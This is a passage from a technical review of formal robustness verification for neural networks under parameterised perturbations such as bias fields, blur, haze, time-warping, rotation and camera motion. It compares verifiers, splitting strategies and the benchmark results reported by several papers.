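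A symbolic lower bound on the margin is a linear function of the coefficients. Every field for which the bound is positive is safe, even if the bound is negative elsewhere in the box. The verifier can discard those safe fields and continue with the smallest box that contains the rest.

For the altered two-pixel margin, the adaptive rule gives 0.07 + a as the lower function. This is positive whenever a is above −0.07, so only the interval from −0.1 to −0.07 remains to be checked. On that interval, h₂ is always off and the margin is at least 0.04. The proof takes two evaluations, compared with three for ReLU splitting and five for repeated halving.

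Shortening a coefficient's range works less well when there are many coefficients, because the others can offset a change in any one of them. Suppose the linear bound falls short of zero by s, and moving one coefficient across its whole range changes the bound by d. The verifier can shorten that coefficient's range only if d is greater than s, and it then keeps a fraction s/d of the range. With a bias field, the constant term is the most likely to meet this condition.

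Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box as described above. Complete clipping also uses the linear constraint to tighten the ranges of individual neurons. It reduced the number of subproblems by 96% on a control-system stability task, from 142 million to 5.3 million, and by 79% on ACAS Xu.

Solving fewer subproblems does not always take less time. On a set of networks for database systems, complete clipping needed 7% fewer subproblems than the best relaxed version but took 2.4 times as long.

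None of these three tasks involves images, and most contest problems with few inputs have fewer than the sixteen coefficients of a bias field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists several with two to six inputs. Sixteen coefficients are therefore relatively hard for input splitting, although they are very few for an image problem.

### Cutting at an angle

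Halving one coefficient at a time can be inefficient when a ReLU's switching point depends on several coefficients together. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs:

max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y between 0 and 1.

The output never exceeds 1, but symbolic bounds give an upper limit of 1.5. The ReLU switches along the diagonal y = x. Some boxes still cross the diagonal no matter how many times the verifier halves the range of x or y, and the box at the corner (1, 1) always has an upper bound slightly above 1. A single cut along the diagonal makes the ReLU linear on both sides and completes the proof.

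The example is extreme because the limit to be proved equals the true maximum. If the limit were 1.01, ordinary halving would succeed once the box at that corner was about 1/64 wide. In practice, therefore, angled cuts mainly reduce the number of boxes.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, picks an unstable ReLU and uses its symbolic bounds to divide the input set. The ReLU is certainly on for all inputs in one part and certainly off for all inputs in another. If the two symbolic bounds differ, a third part can lie between these two. DCut then rotates the coordinate axes to line up with the cut and uses a linear-programming solver to find the new limits. The rotation is a linear layer in front of the network, much like the transform layer for a bias field.

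On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. In one case it proved 64 subproblems where ReluVal proved 33,000, and in another, 17,532 where ReluVal proved 621,592. But it was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because solving the linear programs takes time. Some of the reduction in subproblems may come from better bounds rather than from the angled cuts, since ReluVal dates from 2018 and DCut takes its ReLU lines from a later tool.

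Angled cuts may suit bias fields. A pixel of intensity v reaches the clipping limit where v times the field's multiplier equals 1. All 16 coefficients affect that multiplier, so the boundary is a tilted plane in coefficient space, and halving the range of a single coefficient never cuts along it. Neighbouring pixels of similar brightness have almost the same boundary, so one angled cut could make many clipping ReLUs stable at once. Hjort and Rezine did not test image classifiers, and it is unclear whether the savings would outweigh the extra time per cut.

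### Brightness shifts in medical images

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam found large differences between verifiers even on small medical classifiers. They used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, all reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. For each dataset, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units and a small convolutional network, without any robust training. Test accuracy was about 83% on the X-rays and 69–71% on the skin images.

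The table breaks down how Marabou and α,β-CROWN answered the study's 320 problems:

| Marabou's result | α,β-CROWN: robust | α,β-CROWN: counterexample | α,β-CROWN: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterexample | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Unknown | 6 | 62 | 3 |

The two verifiers never contradicted each other. This is reassuring, although two tools can share a mistake in how the problem was set up. (The totals in the paper's text differ from this table by up to 15 of the 640 runs, which does not affect the overall picture.)

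Of the 68 problems that only α,β-CROWN decided, 62 had counterexamples, so its advantage here came mostly from finding counterexamples rather than proving robustness. A verifier that searches poorly for counterexamples can spend its whole time limit splitting a problem that has no proof.

The undecided cases were most common for brightness shifts on the convolutional skin-image network. This is surprising because a brightness shift has only one coefficient, and halving a single interval should settle nearly every case on a network this small. The verifiers may not have received the problem in that form. The paper describes no transform layer and notes that the coupling between pixels is hard to enforce in standard tools. If the tools treated the pixels as separate variables, they could not benefit from splitting one shared coefficient. In that case, brightness shifts may have been harder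 to verify than noise because of the encoding and the larger radii, rather than the shifts themselves.

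## Blur, filtering and geometric changes: how far the method extends

The transform layer for bias fields adds no error because a shaded image is a linear function of the coefficients. A few numbers also control many other changes to a whole image, but the changed image is not always a linear function of those numbers.

| How pixels depend on the parameters | Examples | What a verifier needs in front of the network |
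|---|---|---|
| Linear | Bias fields, haze, fading from a sharp image to a blurred one | One linear layer, which is exact |
| Piecewise linear | Time-warping of a recording, a purely horizontal shift | Linear layers and ReLUs, which are exact |
| Nonlinear | Rotation, scaling, a change of camera angle | Bounds on each pixel, which are approximate |

### Blur controlled by one variable

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, and applying the same kernel at every pixel is a convolution. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) control the strength of the blur with one variable, z. At z = 0 the kernel leaves the image unchanged, at z = 1 it applies the full blur, and each weight changes linearly with z in between.

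The example is a 3 × 3 motion blur at 45 degrees, which imitates a camera moving diagonally. At full strength, the blur gives the centre pixel and its upper-right and lower-left neighbours a weight of 1/3 each. At strength z, the centre has a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and each neighbour has z/3. The weights always sum to 1, which preserves the overall brightness.

Convolution is linear in the kernel, so the blurred image is

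I + z · (I ∗ A),

where I is the original image, ∗ means convolution, and A holds the slopes of the weights (−2/3 at the centre and 1/3 at the two neighbours). The program computes I ∗ A once and uses it as the only column of the new layer's matrix, with the original image as the bias. If the centre pixel is 0.6 and both neighbours are 0.9, for example, the layer outputs 0.6 + 0.2z for that pixel.

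Brückner and Lomuscio tested this on ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. Their verifier, Venus, used symbolic propagation and input splitting. The table shows how many of the 50 images Venus proved robust. The strength is the largest allowed value of z. A box blur gives every pixel in the kernel equal weight.

| Kernel size | Strength | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion blur (four angles) |
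|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46–47 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 46 | 35–42 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 45–46 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 17–21 |

Venus found a counterexample for every image it did not prove robust, and it never reached the 30-minute limit. The low numbers in the last row therefore come from real weaknesses of the network, not from loose bounds. They are unsurprising, since a full box blur of size 9 averages 81 pixels in an image only 32 pixels wide.

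This problem has only one variable to split, so it is much easier than a bias field with 16 coefficients. The certificates are also narrower, since a proof for motion blur at 45 degrees does not cover blur at 30 degrees.

The method allows several kernels at once, each with its own strength, but a box of strengths can include combinations that are not blurs. If four 3 × 3 motion blurs all reached full strength, the centre weight would be 1 − 4 · (2/3), or about −1.67. Limiting each strength to 0.25 prevents this but also excludes a full blur in any one direction.

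### The comparison with independent pixel ranges

As a baseline, Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented a 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed. The method gives each pixel a range from the smallest to the largest value in its neighbourhood and lets all pixels vary independently. It did not prove any image robust on any of the four benchmarks, even with the smallest kernel.

The result is weaker evidence for the linear layer than it looks, because the baseline also covers a much larger set of perturbations. It allows every kernel whose weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, including one that shifts the whole image by a pixel, and the kernels can differ between neighbouring pixels. In the example above, the baseline's range for the centre pixel would be at least 0.6 to 0.9, whereas a motion blur of strength 0.2 only moves that pixel from 0.6 to 0.64.

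A fairer baseline would let each pixel vary independently within the range that the chosen blur can produce for it. Comparing against it would isolate the benefit of coupling the pixels, but Brückner and Lomuscio report no such test.

### Linearity can depend on the choice of parameter

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) models haze as (1 − ε)x + εC, where x is the original image, C is the colour of the haze and ε is its density. This model is linear in ε, and the paper formally verifies robustness to it. For blur and contrast, the paper assesses robustness only by testing.

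Their blur is Gaussian, and its weights depend nonlinearly on its width. Brückner and Lomuscio avoid this nonlinearity by fixing the full blur and blending it in gradually. Blending in a wide blur leaves a sharp picture with a faint haze around its edges, while a narrow Gaussian blur softens the edges themselves, so a linear model may be somewhat less realistic.

For contrast, a change of variable removes the difficulty without changing the images. Paterson and colleagues use the formula (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), followed by clipping. With c = 1/(1 − ε), this becomes

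0.5 + c(x − 0.5),

which is linear in c. As ε goes from 0 to 0.5, c goes from 1 to 2 and produces exactly the same images. A transform layer followed by the clipping layer could therefore represent this change of contrast exactly.

The haze results also show that the choice of perturbation can change how networks compare. On one image of a speed-limit sign, two small networks tolerated the same amount of pixelwise noise, 0.002, but one tolerated haze up to a density of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On all 30 images that Paterson and colleagues formally verified, ordinary testing found the same haze threshold as the proof. When a perturbation has only one parameter, a good search may already find nearly every failure, so a proof is probably more useful in practice when there are more parameters.

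### Time-warping and filtering

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2025) presents VeriS, a tool that builds perturbation layers for images, sound recordings and electrocardiograms. Filters such as echo are convolutions, so VeriS represents them with one linear layer. Time-warping speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others, which moves the samples instead of reweighting them.

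Under time-warping, sample i takes its value from position i + zc_i, where c_i is its full offset and z is the strength of the warp. This position usually falls between two samples, so VeriS interpolates:

x'_i = Σ_j ψ(i + zc_i − j) x_j, with ψ(k) = max(0, 1 − |k|).

Take a recording with samples 1, 4, 2 and 3, and suppose the third sample has an offset of −1.5. As z goes from 0 to 1, the position it reads from moves from 3 to 1.5. Its value rises from 2 to 4 at z = 2/3, then falls to 2.5. Both parts are straight lines, so ReLUs can represent the change exactly:

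|k| = ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k) and ψ(k) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(k) − ReLU(−k)).

VeriS combines this rewriting with merging consecutive linear steps. The verifier solved 947 of the 1,944 time-warping problems with both changes and none without them. The improvement probably comes from how verifiers handle absolute values rather than from a mathematical advantage of ReLUs. The tightest linear upper bounds on ReLU(k) and ReLU(−k) add up to the tightest linear upper bound on |k|, and their linear lower bounds can add up to any valid linear lower bound on |k| through the origin. A verifier with good built-in rules for absolute values could therefore compute the same bounds.

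VeriS solved 4,289 of the 5,508 problems (78%), with a time limit of 30 seconds for filtering and 60 seconds for time-warping. It proved robustness in 3,529 cases (64% of all problems) and found counterexamples in 760. It solved 94% of the filtering problems but only 49% of the time-warping ones.

Size is one reason for this difference. The time-warping layer uses three ReLUs for every pair of samples, so a recording with 4,000 samples needs 3 × 4,000² = 48 million ReLUs. The same kind of network with filtering has about 41,000 neurons in total. When the offsets are small, most pairs of samples are too far apart to affect each other, so a much smaller encoding should be possible.

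The filtering results also support splitting the perturbation variable z instead of the ReLUs. On echo filters, α,β-CROWN solved 90% of the problems when it split z and 20% when it split ReLUs.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* also tests independent ranges for each input element. This method proved none of the 3,564 filtering cases, while the linear layer proved 2,582. The ranges again come from the extreme values in a whole neighbourhood, so the comparison has the same flaw as Brückner and Lomuscio's.

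### A wildfire detector

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified a network of about 92,000 parameters that looks for wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. They checked it against one linear and one nonlinear perturbation.

For the linear perturbation, the property to verify was that making a fire up to twice as bright never lowers the detector's confidence. The image is the background plus a fire pattern multiplied by one variable. α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases in an average of under four minutes, with 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples. Even a tiny drop in confidence counts as a counterexample, so these results do not mean that the detector would miss brighter fires.

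The nonlinear perturbation is the blur from the sensor's optics, which depends on the fire's horizontal and vertical position, its intensity and the width of the blur. The function that the sensor's manufacturer supplies for this blur is nonlinear, and current verifiers cannot easily handle it. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network to approximate the function and placed that network in front of the detector.

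The detector had to recognise the fire under every allowed blur. The verifier proved this in 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212, and reached the four-hour time limit in the other 1,251. These total 2,011 cases, but the description of the experiment gives 1,698. An average proof took about 2.2 hours. The extra parameters probably explain much of the increase in proof time, though the added network also contributes.

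These certificates cover the imitation network's output, not the manufacturer's blur function. Refaeli and colleagues found that the imitation error on held-out samples was smaller than the sensor's noise, but it could be larger on other inputs. They plan to verify the imitation network too. A proven limit on its error would extend the certificates to the manufacturer's function, because the verifier could then allow that much independent noise in each of the 25 pixels that the blur affects.

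### Linear bounds for rotation

To rotate an image by an angle θ, a program takes each pixel of the new image, rotates its position backwards, and interpolates between the four nearest original pixels. The position depends on the sine and cosine of θ, the interpolation multiplies a horizontal weight by a vertical one, and the pixel's value has a kink wherever the position crosses into a new group of four pixels. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that the value is therefore generally neither linear nor smooth in θ. A purely horizontal shift or shear needs no vertical interpolation, so each pixel's value is piecewise linear in the amount of shift or shear, as with time-warping.

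A verifier can still use symbolic propagation if each pixel first gets a lower and an upper linear function of the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how an earlier method, DeepG, finds the lower one:

1. It rotates the image by several sample angles and records the pixel's value at each.
2. It fits the line that stays at or below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
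3. It computes a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
4. It uses this constant to limit how far the value could fall below the line between samples, and lowers the line by that amount.

Suppose the gap is 0.02 in the middle of an interval 0.1 degrees wide and can change by at most 0.5 per degree. It cannot fall below 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.005 anywhere in the interval, so lowering the line by 0.005 makes it a valid bound. Dividing the interval into smaller parts and repeating the calculation usually gives a smaller correction.

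IBP corresponds to using horizontal lines, which discard the angle. Sloping lines keep some of the coupling between pixels, but less than a transform layer does. Each pixel can still vary independently between its two lines, which introduces some error before the verifier reaches the network.

Batten and colleagues tighten these bounds by using several lines above and below each pixel, and their method resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues instead make DeepG faster. They prove that the best line always touches at least one sample, so their program can use a formula to find the best slope through each sample and then pick the best result. It also replaces the repeated subdivision with a fixed grid. Both calculations run in parallel on a graphics card, making the method up to 526 times as fast at a similar precision.

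### Camera motion

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the pixel bounds to homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves. A homography divides by the distance to the surface, which adds another nonlinearity.

The tests used networks from the verification contests and 100 images per dataset. When the camera turned sideways by up to 5 degrees, 25% of the handwritten digits and 7% of the CIFAR-10 images were certified. For digits, the figure was 76% at 1 degree and zero at 10. No traffic signs were certified under any of the six camera motions tested. For a separate classifier, which reports whether a runway is visible to an approaching aircraft, 16% of images were certified under shifts of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1 degree.

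These low rates are an imprecise measure of the networks' weaknesses because the pixel bounds also include images that no camera motion could produce. The resulting error grows with the angle. Splitting the range of angles would probably give more proofs, as Durand and colleagues suggest.

Computing the pixel bounds can also take longer than verifying the network. On CIFAR-10, the bounds took an average of about 31 minutes and the verification took 41 seconds. For a bias field, the equivalent step only requires multiplying the image by 16 fixed patterns.

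Randomized smoothing avoids these bounds. It replaces the network with a smoothed version that classifies many randomly transformed copies of the image and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough majority, there is a statistical guarantee, with a small chance of error, that the vote would stay the same under every transformation in a given range. This works for larger networks and datasets, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version, and classifying one image can take up to 10,000 evaluations of the network.

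### Plain IBP can work on narrow intervals

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) get strong results using plain IBP for both training and certification, which is evidence that symbolic bounds are not needed. However, they divide the range of angles into very narrow intervals.

For each batch, the program picks a random angle and computes IBP bounds on a small interval around it, because covering the whole range at every training step would take too long. The training loss combines the ordinary loss at that angle with the worst-case loss over the interval. After training, the verifier checks intervals that together cover the full range.

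The table compares this method with adversarial training followed by certification with DeepG. The DeepG figures are for 100 images, and the IBP figures are for 10,000.

| Perturbation | Method | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certification time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | Adversarial training, DeepG | 99.1% | 86.0% | 19.12 s |
| | IBP | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.00045 s |
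| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | Adversarial training, DeepG | 71.2% | 65.0% | 78.18 s |
| | IBP | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.465 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | Adversarial training, DeepG | 68.5% | 39.0% | 18.92 s |
| | IBP | 70.1% | 51.0% | 0.263 s |

For the 10-degree rotation, IBP also reached 65% on the 100 images used for DeepG. Training took 6.1 seconds per epoch, compared with 5.1 for ordinary training on randomly rotated images.

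IBP works here because each interval changes the pixels very little. For the 10-degree rotation, the average pixel range during certification was about 0.00005, or roughly 1/70 of one 8-bit step. Narrower input ranges give proportionally narrower output ranges, at least while no ReLU switches on or off, so even bounds a thousand times too wide can leave the margin positive.

The narrow intervals also remove most of the unnecessary robustness that IBP otherwise requires. The tiny boxes stay close to the real rotated images, so the network only has to be robust to very slight pixelwise noise around each one.

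The drawback is that this approach needs many intervals. On MNIST, each interval is 0.25 degrees wide, so 240 cover the full range. For the 10-degree rotation on CIFAR-10, the reported pixel ranges imply about 100,000 intervals. IBP can check all of these in under half a second.

The two methods in the table differ in both training and verifier, so the table does not isolate the effect of the bounds. In a separate comparison on the same CIFAR-10 rotation, adversarial training gave a certified accuracy of 38.8%, while ordinary training on rotated images gave 0.04%. Narrow intervals are therefore not enough, and the network must also be trained to have tight IBP bounds.

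The method also worked on a network that predicts steering angles from road images. With rotations of up to 2 degrees, the guaranteed range of its output was 5.4 degrees wide on average, compared with 180 degrees after ordinary training.

### Narrow boxes for bias fields

Narrow intervals are practical for a rotation because it has only one parameter. The largest case that Yang and colleagues tried has five parameters, but they divided the ranges of only three, so 16,384 boxes were enough. Dividing the ranges of all 16 parameters of a third-order bias field into narrow intervals would produce far too many boxes to certify.

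Training does not have this problem, because each step uses only one randomly chosen box. The program could pick a random bias field, let each coefficient vary slightly around its chosen value, and compute IBP bounds on that small box. The number of coefficients would hardly affect the amount of computation.

Narrowing only the range of the constant term, which causes most of the brightness change, would help. At ε = 0.40, a very narrow range would reduce IBP's radius for a mid-grey pixel at the centre of the image from about 60 steps on the 8-bit scale to about 9. At the most strongly affected corner, the radius would only halve, from 102 to 51, so training at large radii would require narrowing the other ranges too.

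Henriksen and Lomuscio did not test a baseline of this kind, and it could be a stronger baseline to compare with RSIP-SSIP than the RSIP-IBP they used. Certifying the full box afterwards would probably still require symbolic bounds, even if IBP is good enough for training.
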